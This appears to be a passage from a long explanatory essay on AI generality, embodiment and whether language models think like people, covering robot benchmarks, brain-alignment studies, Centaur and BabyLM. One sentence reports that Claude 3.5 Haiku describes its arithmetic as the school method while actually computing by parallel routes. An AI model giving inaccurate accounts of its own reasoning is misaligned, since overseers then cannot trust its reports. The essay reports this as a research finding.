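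Deep Blue scores very low because it earns reward in only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which action has brought reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, an imaginary agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the agent's experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

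Nobody can compute the score exactly, because K is not computable. To show that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may never stop running, and Turing proved that no program can detect this in every case. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests approximating the score by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combining the results.

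A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists two problems with the measure, this dependence and a bias towards agents that do well in simple environments. If we chose a computer on which faces and conversations had short descriptions, people would probably score much better. So even with a measure that doesn't refer to people, someone has to decide which tasks should count most.

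### Tasks that people cannot learn

Yampolskiy argues more directly that people are not general. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. Narrow AI systems can estimate what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recover a password from the sound of typing, or tell from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Yampolskiy thinks no person without a computer could learn to do these things efficiently.

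This definition is very demanding. If a bat can learn to navigate by echoes better than any machine, and a machine can learn chess, which the bat cannot, neither is general. Yampolskiy accepts that an AGI must be able to learn anything that can be learned efficiently, and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. Most definitions in earlier sections require much less. The No Free Lunch theorem would still apply to an AI that can choose among many algorithms, although Yampolskiy says it would not, because the rule for choosing an algorithm is part of the learner and the theorem applies to the learner as a whole.

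Yampolskiy's examples are also weaker evidence than they seem of what people can't learn, since few people have spent years trying to tell from retinas whether someone smokes. He mentions that some people have memorised 100,000 digits of π, which most of us would have thought impossible. He proposes a better way to identify tasks people can't learn, by estimating how fast an average person could process the material and checking whether the task would take more than 120 years.

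LeCun's best example is a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently shuffles its million fibres. The brain would receive the same information as before, but signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart. Since cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people. Unlike a random function, this task has plenty of structure, and a machine could learn it. A network that connects every input to every unit, and starts with random weights, would learn equally well from shuffled and unshuffled pictures. With ordinary pictures, it would usually need more examples than a network designed for them, because it does not assume that nearby points are related.

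Nobody has tried the operation, so the result is only a prediction, but psychologists have measured something similar in route planning. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. They are much worse at finding the longest route, and Chollet reports that they do worse than a simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. Both tasks use the same map and arithmetic, so the difference suggests that people rely on habits suited to short routes.

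The evidence from chess is less clear. LeCun says that people are terrible at it because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* covers a talk in which he made the same point about route planning and solving equations. Goldfeder and colleagues add that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis finds it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Losing to a computer shows that people do not play chess at the highest possible level, but it is weak evidence of how many different games they can learn.

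Hassabis's examples also have a weakness. People invented chess and aeroplanes, so both were bound to be within human ability. A list of human achievements leaves out whatever was too hard for anyone to attempt, and this is the strongest form of LeCun's point about blind spots.

### What a person could do with unlimited paper

LeCun's count rules out generality for any finite system, but Hassabis's criterion is too easy to meet. With enough memory and time, the chip in a washing machine could also run any program.

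A person with pen and paper could likewise follow the instructions of a chess program. But Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. Someone who worked through one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to examine that many, and more than a thousand years to examine as many as Deep Blue could in three minutes. We therefore can't infer much about what a person can do in a lifetime from the theoretical ability to run any program.

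Running a program is also different from learning one. A new computer can run any program, but it learns nothing until someone installs a program that learns. LeCun compared the ability to run any program with the theorem that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function, because networks with a single layer between input and output usually need far too many units in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even histograms have this flexibility, so it cannot explain why neural networks learn well. Likewise, the fact that a person could imitate a Turing machine does not explain human learning. Hassabis needs evidence about how much people learn from a realistic amount of experience.

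### What is verbal and what we could measure

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it makes no sense to call a system general without specifying a distribution of tasks and a budget of time, memory and data. Any system that succeeds at one task and fails at another will pass if tested only on the first and fail if tested only on the second. This follows almost immediately from defining generality by performance on a distribution, but it does show that LeCun and Hassabis leave the tasks and the budget unstated.

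Majumdar also shows that a system can stop counting as general when only the tests change. Suppose a system counts as general if it succeeds on at least 95% of tasks. If testers replace 6% of the tests with a task it always fails, it can succeed on at most 94% and is no longer general. Majumdar calls such changes arbitrarily small, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which is 5% here.

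Majumdar rejects "human-level" as a formal criterion because people differ and there is no standard list of human tasks. Burnell and colleagues avoid much of this problem by specifying the tasks, the tools and the sample of people, but their results would still apply only to the tasks they chose.

Much of the dispute is thus about what "general" means, and no experiment could show which meaning is correct. Neither people nor machines are general if the word means being able to represent every possible function, but both are if it means being able to run any program with unlimited time and memory. If it means being able to learn most of the things that people do, people are general by definition.

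Experiments could test how quickly human learning gets worse as tasks become less like those that evolution and culture have prepared people for, and whether AI systems' learning gets worse in the same way. Chollet has proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, but the choice of tasks matters as much as the score here, because researchers who pick the tasks themselves will tend to pick ones that people can understand. Drawing on Legg and Hutter's measure, they could instead generate small games from random short programs and count how many attempts people and AI systems need to reach a given level of performance with the same tools.

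Researchers could also pair familiar tasks with disguised versions that have the same logic, such as a game with its picture scrambled or its goal reversed. If people learned the disguised versions almost as quickly, Hassabis would be right that human learning is very broad. If people did no better than chance on the disguised versions while some machine learned both versions equally well, that would support LeCun. Since the choice of programming language affects which random games are likely, researchers would have to repeat the first experiment in several languages and check whether people and machines still ranked in the same order.

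## How much of human intelligence depends on having a body

People do all their learning with a body, so it is hard to tell how much of their intelligence comes from having one. Researchers can study animals and people who lack part of the usual bodily experience, such as sight or control over their movements. Language models are a more extreme case, because they learn from recorded text and images and have no body.

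### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

For *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from about three hours a day in a lit carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked around the carousel while a mechanical linkage carried the other along in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten changed its view by taking steps.

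Held and Hein then gave the kittens three tests. They checked whether a kitten put out its paws as they lowered it towards a surface, whether it blinked at an approaching object, and whether it avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The walking kittens behaved normally. The carried ones failed, but caught up after about two days of running around in the light. Held had already seen something similar in adults who viewed a displaced image of their surroundings. According to Simply Psychology's *Held and Hein (1963) Kitten Carosel*, the adults adapted to it if they moved themselves but not if someone else moved them.

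So an animal seems to need practice at moving to connect what it sees with what it does. But all three tests involve using sight to guide or protect the body, so we can't conclude that the carried kittens were less intelligent in other ways. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk, yet they generally score in the normal range on intelligence tests. These children are far from passive, though, because they can still look around, listen and get other people to do things.

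### What blind people know about colour

Someone blind from birth can't learn about colour by touch, smell or taste, so whatever they know about it must come from language. According to a *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can reason about what gives things their colours.

Blind and sighted people even share some associations that nobody would normally explain. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age did too, but less strongly.

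Blind and sighted people's knowledge differs in its details and in how they use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort them into groups. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about the colours of objects whose colour serves no purpose.

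This is good evidence that language can replace much of what one sense provides, but weaker evidence that it could replace all the senses, because blind people still touch, hear and move. Their brains also adapt. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people born blind, the back of the brain, which normally handles vision, responds to language instead. This adaptation may help them understand complicated sentences.

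### What models learn about the senses from text

Language models can recover some of the structure of the physical world from text. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which models trained only on text partly reproduced how people perceive colours as similar or different. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark were able to read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of Llama 2, another text-only model. This is possible because the people who wrote the text could see colours and travel between cities. *Language writ large* suggests that constraints built into human language itself also help models do so well without senses.

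In the most detailed comparison with people, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,000 words on the same scales that people had used. Some scales measured emotion, size or how easy something is to imagine. Others measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions with the feet, hands, mouth and other parts of the body. According to Ciaccio and Rinaldi's summary in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), the models' ratings were closest to people's on the scales that involved neither the senses nor movement, less close on the senses, and least close on movement.

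An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives rank correlations between people and two of the models for 4,442 words. A rank correlation is 1 if a model and people put the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| What the ratings measured | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
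| How good or bad the thing is | Above 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median for emotion, salience and imagery | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median for the senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Training on images seems to narrow the gap. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that are closely related to sight in people's own ratings. Across the 18 scales, the correlation between a scale's improvement and its relation to sight was 0.77. In the 2025 study, Google's Gemini, which also learned from images, did better than the text-only models on vision-related scales. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and OpenAI has published little about them, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

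Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with individual people, who often disagree with each other. On taste, touch and the use of the hands, GPT-4 agreed with a typical person about as well as two people agree with each other, although it has no tongue, skin or hands. It agreed less well on smell, hearing and the use of the legs and torso.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how researchers question the models. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of other words. The models may already have had the relevant information without using it as people do. But the sample ratings came from people with bodies, so this training also gave the models a little second-hand information about bodily experience.

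According to some theories, abstract concepts also rest on sensory and emotional experience. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two experiments in which people list properties of such concepts, this time with 21 language models, and found a large, consistent difference between what people and models drew on. But it also found features inside Google's Gemma models related to the senses, internal bodily states and social life. So a model can represent these things without drawing on them as people do when describing a concept.

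None of these studies shows that the models' differences from people make them worse at anything else. A model can give odd ratings for "kick" and still write a good report on a football match. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that lacking a connection to the senses does not by itself disqualify a language model as a model of the mind, and that it is more useful to ask how well the model explains human behaviour.

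### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained it by pointing out, as Brooks and Korteling's group also did, that perceiving and moving evolved long before abstract reasoning. Animals that perceived or moved badly tended to die, so these abilities now work so well that we hardly notice them, and they seem easy. People are not especially good at abstract reasoning, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to match them at it.

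If this explanation is right, our oldest abilities should be the hardest for machines to match. A competing explanation is that machines do well wherever developers have plenty of data or can easily simulate the task. The internet contains trillions of words but very few records of the forces in a hand as it picks up a wet plate. Both explanations predict that chatbots will be ahead of household robots, so to choose between them we have to look at which physical tasks are hard for robots.

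### What robots could do in late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its latest model for turning camera images and instructions into movement (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). DeepMind and Apptronik tested it on Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order the cars would need them. After a few weeks of additional training, it succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

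This is a real factory job, and no general-purpose model could have done it a few years earlier. But a 96% success rate still means one failure in every 25 attempts. As 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out, DeepMind did not say how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran, so we can't compare the robot with a worker. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao says the last 4% will be difficult, and Parada says developers have to choose between high accuracy at particular tasks and the ability to do many.

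Other results show the same trade-off. The Chinese company X Square Robot reported that its model completed 55.1% of 312 physical tasks without task-specific training, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). Success can also vary widely between similar tasks that a person would find easy. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that DeepMind's previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the threads first.

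General language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had nine of them write code to move a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

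OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and taking a part from a conveyor and fitting it onto a cart. All nine models walked the robot to its destination every time without moving any of the packages on the way. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

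The models struggled mostly with gripping. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile.

These results support Moravec's observation, since a model that can easily work out a checkmate or a sum still can't do the laundry. The results fit his explanation less well. Walking evolved long before the precise use of hands, so it should be harder for robots, yet they walked perfectly and gripped badly. The comparison is not quite fair, because a separate controller kept the robot balanced. But engineers can train such controllers in simulation, where a robot can practise walking indefinitely and fall over without damage. Soft cloth is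 much harder to simulate than a floor, so handling it is harder to practise. How easily a robot can practise a skill therefore explains this pattern better than how long ago the skill evolved, although evolution may still explain why the pattern surprises us so much.

Some of the failures also have little to do with the model's abilities. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, the company Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new software that let it send several commands at once and adjust their speed, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes, which is still very slow for something a person does in seconds.

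In RoboDojo, a simulated test of 42 tasks, GPT-6 Astra did very well when a task required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but it struggled to insert tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models have nearly the opposite weaknesses. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that the best of them were more precise but could not handle changes in what a task meant. Astra briefly ranked first overall, partly because the test included so many tasks of the kind it was good at.

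Earlier language models could only plan a robot's steps and leave the movements to another system. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, though it may pause for seconds before each movement. So what a model learns from recorded data carries over to controlling a body, which counts against the view that intelligence must start with physical skill.

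### Counting the bytes a child sees

LeCun thinks text alone will never produce human-level AI. In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that most human knowledge is about how the world works and never gets put into words.

In 2024 LeCun supported this claim with an estimate of how much data a child receives through the eyes by the age of four. He later revised his assumptions, and the revision makes a large difference:

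| | Original estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Nerve fibres from both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Data through the eyes | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Tokens of training text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Eyes compared with text | About 58 times as much | About 1.3 times as much |

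In the later estimate, two million fibres each carry one byte a second for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, which gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. This estimate has better support. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or slightly more than one byte per fibre.

LeCun's point still holds after the revision. It is striking that a four-year-old has received as much data as a model gets from most of the text on the internet, while hearing only a tiny fraction as many words. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. Much of what we see hardly changes from one moment to the next, which is why software can compress video so well. Text is already compressed in a sense, because writers have picked out what they thought was worth saying.

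The total also depends on where we measure it. Tegmark's figure for conscious processing was at most 50 bits a second, so a child would consciously process at most about 360 million bytes in the same 16,000 hours, less than a millionth of LeCun's original estimate. Neither total is wrong, but the brain learns from some unknown amount in between.

Blind children are the clearest counterexample to a simple reading of LeCun's argument. They receive little or nothing through their optic nerves, yet they grow up as intelligent as other people. LeCun can reasonably reply that they learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement. But then the requirement is some kind of direct experience of the world, and a count of visual bytes doesn't tell us how much is enough.

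His conclusion applies only to models that learn from text alone, and the leading models now learn from images as well. He also doesn't say that AI needs a body. People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube in about half an hour, so a developer could match a child's hours of seeing without building a robot. But the kitten experiment suggests that watching video might not be enough, because the model, like the kitten in the basket, doesn't control what it sees.

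LeCun's claim has held up better for physical abilities than for mathematics and programming. His argument gave little reason to expect systems that learned mostly from text to prove new theorems or write long programs, but language models already do both. However, the best of them still can't reliably load a dishwasher, and the models of 2025 were poor at spotting physically impossible videos. Nobody has shown that text is enough for human-level intelligence if that includes everyday physical competence, as it does for Hassabis.

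### A carousel for machines

A system that can learn from what people with bodies have written does not appear to need a body of its own to do mathematics, write programs, hold a conversation, or know which colours are alike and where cities are. Guiding movement by sight and handling objects do appear to need practice, or at least recordings of someone else doing these things, but the practice can take place in a simulation. Nothing so far supports Jaeger's view that the body has to be alive.

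It is much less clear whether practice at acting would also improve a model's reasoning, by giving it a better sense of what happens when things fall, bend or get in the way. Brooks and the later Dreyfus would expect it to. We can't find out by comparing today's models, because they differ in size, training data and much else besides their experience of the physical world.

Researchers could find out by repeating Held and Hein's experiment with machines. They would train three networks of the same design on the same text. The first would also learn to control a simulated robot. The second would receive a recording of everything the first robot sensed and every command it got, but would never control anything. The third would get extra text instead, and all three would get the same amount of computing power. The researchers would then test the networks on an unfamiliar robot after a few practice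 attempts, on videos of physically impossible events, on written problems such as how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase, and on mathematics.

If the first network did better than the second only with the unfamiliar robot, acting would matter for movement and recordings would be enough for the rest. If it also did better on the sofa problem, that would be good evidence that acting in the world improves reasoning about it. If the third network matched the others on everything except the robot, text would contain nearly all the physical knowledge needed for reasoning. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with larger networks and more data, since an advantage that disappears as networks grow would show only that bodies make learning faster.

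## Whether AI systems that learn differently come to think like people

A language model learns very differently from a person, with no body and no childhood. It might still come to think in similar ways, much as birds and bats evolved wings separately. Researchers have looked for signs of this inside models, in their choices and mistakes, and in how quickly they learn.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

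In a typical brain study, volunteers read or listen to text while a scanner or implanted electrodes record activity in the areas that respond to language. The researchers run the same text through a language model and record the activity of its units in each layer. They then fit a regression that predicts each small patch of brain from a weighted sum of those units, and test it on text they held back. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, score the predictions as

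R² = 1 − E_model/E_average,

where E_model is the mean squared error of the predictions and E_average is the error from always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the model gives 9, R² is 0.1. Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers often divide the score by an estimate of the best score anyone could get.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion weights, did best, and on one set it accounted for 100% of the explainable variation. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also did well, which led some researchers to suspect that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, resembles the brain even before training.

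Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings. In the set with the 100% score, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan after each sentence. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans of neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so many test sentences came from the same passages as the sentences used to fit the regression. To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained only information about which sentences were close together in a passage. It beat GPT2-XL and accounted for about 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

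When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages for testing, GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity. Most of what it predicted could be explained by the length of each sentence, its position in the passage, and a representation of each word that ignores context. Word senses and sentence structure added only a little. Sentence length and position explained everything the untrained model predicted. A newer analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, similarly found that position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what the untrained model predicted in all three sets of recordings. These results remove the main reason to think that transformers are brain-like by design.

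Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a stricter test. A model had to beat controls such as random features and its own time-shifted activity, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain recordings, lose accuracy in the right places when Jia removed a particular mechanism, and come close to the agreement between one brain recording and another. None of the 146 comparisons passed. This is weak evidence that models are unlike brains, because the test may be too strict. When Jia used brain recordings in place of a model, repeated recordings passed the checks that applied to them, but in another dataset one person's recordings failed to match another's.

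Experiments that change brain activity or the model are more informative than correlations. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites work by Greta Tuckute and colleagues, who used a language model to find sentences it predicted would raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas, and they did. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models made to match brain activity less closely became worse at language tasks. This suggests that good language models need something that brains also have, but it could be as basic as information about which words are in the sentence.

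Some parts of language models also correspond to parts of the brain. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* found that different attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, predict activity in different brain regions. But *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* points out that a model's middle layers usually predict brain activity best, while its last layers are best at predicting the next word. So brains and models may share useful features of language without both having learned them by predicting words. A regression can show that a brain and a model share information, but not whether they use it in the same steps.

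### Whether large networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, pictures or something else. Their reasons were that few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find one of them, and that networks tend to favour simple solutions. If this is right, the brain might converge on the same model, since it also handles many tasks in the same world.

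Huh and colleagues tested whether vision networks and language models represent things similarly, using 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each item, they listed the ten pictures that a vision network represented most similarly and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score was the fraction of items that the two lists shared, so two shared items out of ten gave 0.2. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the average score reached only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 and a perfect match would give 1. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with a lot of noise or a poor match.

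Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more items in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision network's nearest neighbours are cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. The nearest neighbours of two vision networks continued to match as the collection grew, so size alone did not cause the drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

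Part of the apparent convergence may also be a statistical artefact. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 30 layers in each, there are 900 comparisons, and some will look good by luck. Wider layers can also raise the scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated these effects by shuffling the captions, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

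They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove evidence of overall convergence, because of how it treats the best match over layers. It is therefore still unknown whether the overall arrangements converge. The result for neighbours is also imprecise, since Koepke and colleagues point out that the ten nearest items out of 1,024 reveal only coarse categories.

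An AI system and a person could agree completely about which things are similar and still reason by different methods. Two people can agree that 36 is close to 37, for example, and still add 59 to 36 in different ways. The clearest case so far is Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic found in 2025 that the model adds by parallel routes but describes itself as using the method taught in school. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it thinks as people do.

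### A model trained on human choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025) tried to build one model that would predict human behaviour in almost any psychology experiment. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds. The researchers then trained Llama to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

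In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks. It still did well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, for instance from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third slot machine to a task with two. Its internal activity also matched brain scans better than before the extra training, although the problems with brain prediction make this hard to interpret.

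Critics dispute the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method could fit almost any data with regularities, even data that don't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's human-like outputs don't show that its processes are human-like. A calculator, for example, could imitate a person's delays and mistakes without calculating the way a person does.

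Other critics found that Centaur does not always behave like a person either. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall a string of 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven, so it does not have the small working memory that shapes many human choices. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to always give the same response. A person who understood the order would have followed it, but Centaur often went on predicting what people had chosen in the original task. Its accuracy therefore seems to depend partly on patterns in the records of choices.

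### Which mistakes models share with people

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2024 that language models, like people, reason better when the logical answer is also the believable one. For example, the argument "all birds are animals, some animals are pets, therefore some birds are pets" has a true conclusion, but it doesn't follow, because the pets might all be cats. Many people accept such arguments, and the models tended to make the same kind of mistake.

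Thomas McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues looked for mistakes that people would have less reason to make. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. A person applying the rule letter by letter might guess a few words, but would have no reason to fail so often on the unlikely sentences. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better overall but still did worse on unlikely messages.

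Reading times show both similarities and differences between language models and people. People spend longer on words that are hard to predict, and a language model's probabilities give a fairly good estimate of how much longer. But Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that the largest models they tested fitted human reading times less well than smaller ones, although they were better at predicting text. The large models had learned so much text that they could predict names and other rare words that still slow people down.

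Better performance can therefore make a model less like a person. The same model may also share one human bias and reverse another, as the study of management decisions found, so it is not enough to say that a model makes human mistakes.

### The words a child hears

By the age of five, when children's grammar is close to an adult's, they have heard about 50 million words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a child. For the largest models the difference is greater still:

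| Learner | Words | Multiple of the child's total |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age five | 50 million | 1 |
| Model in the main BabyLM contest | Up to 100 million | Up to 2 |
| Model trained on 30 trillion tokens | About 22 trillion | About 450,000 |

The last row assumes an average of three-quarters of a word per token. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its text, and the child can see what people are talking about. A fairer comparison would give both the same amount of language and test only grammar.

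BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, does roughly this. Its main track limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, and a smaller track limits them to 10 million. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited training to about ten passes through the text. Most entries are scored on BLiMP, a grammar test with 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Individual people score about 90%, and a majority vote of 20 people scores 96%.

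The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and only 86% after 100 million. Models did much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. To turn "The dog that can swim is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the main verb and ask "Is the dog that can swim hungry?" A learner who simply moved the first suitable verb would ask "Can the dog that swim is hungry?" Children learn the rule based on sentence structure, while the small models leaned towards the one based on word order. On a test of forming questions, the models did hardly better than chance.

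Realistic data did not reliably help models learn grammar. Small models trained on conversations with children got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test, as those trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children learn differently, or that children use information in speech that text leaves out, such as who is speaking. Their results do not prove the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that people are born with rules of grammar, but they undermine the claim that language models have already refuted it, because models that learn grammar well were trained on far more words than any child hears.

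In 2025 the contest added a separate prize for human-likeness. Judges compared each model with people on reading times, the order in which it learned words, and how it formed the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed". *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks scored 58.3 on those tasks and 8.4 for human-likeness. The human-likeness winner scored 53.2 on language tasks and 31.5 for human-likeness. In the other tracks, models that did better on one measure tended to do better on the other. Human-likeness and ability are therefore related, but training for one doesn't guarantee the other.

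*BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announced the fourth round, which added a track with Dutch and Chinese as well as English. By early May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best scores in that track on each language's version of BLiMP were 80.75% for English, 81.7% for Dutch and 78.6% for Chinese. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes an English model with about 12 million weights that scored 71.2% in the 10-million-word track, almost the same as an official model two and a half times its size. These partial results show that small models can use their weights more efficiently, but they don't show that the models have caught up with children.

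Charpentier and colleagues also found that their small models could not learn reliably from a few examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the parts of a network that enable such learning develop only after it has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A large model needs more text than a person encounters before it can learn quickly, but it may then need very few examples.

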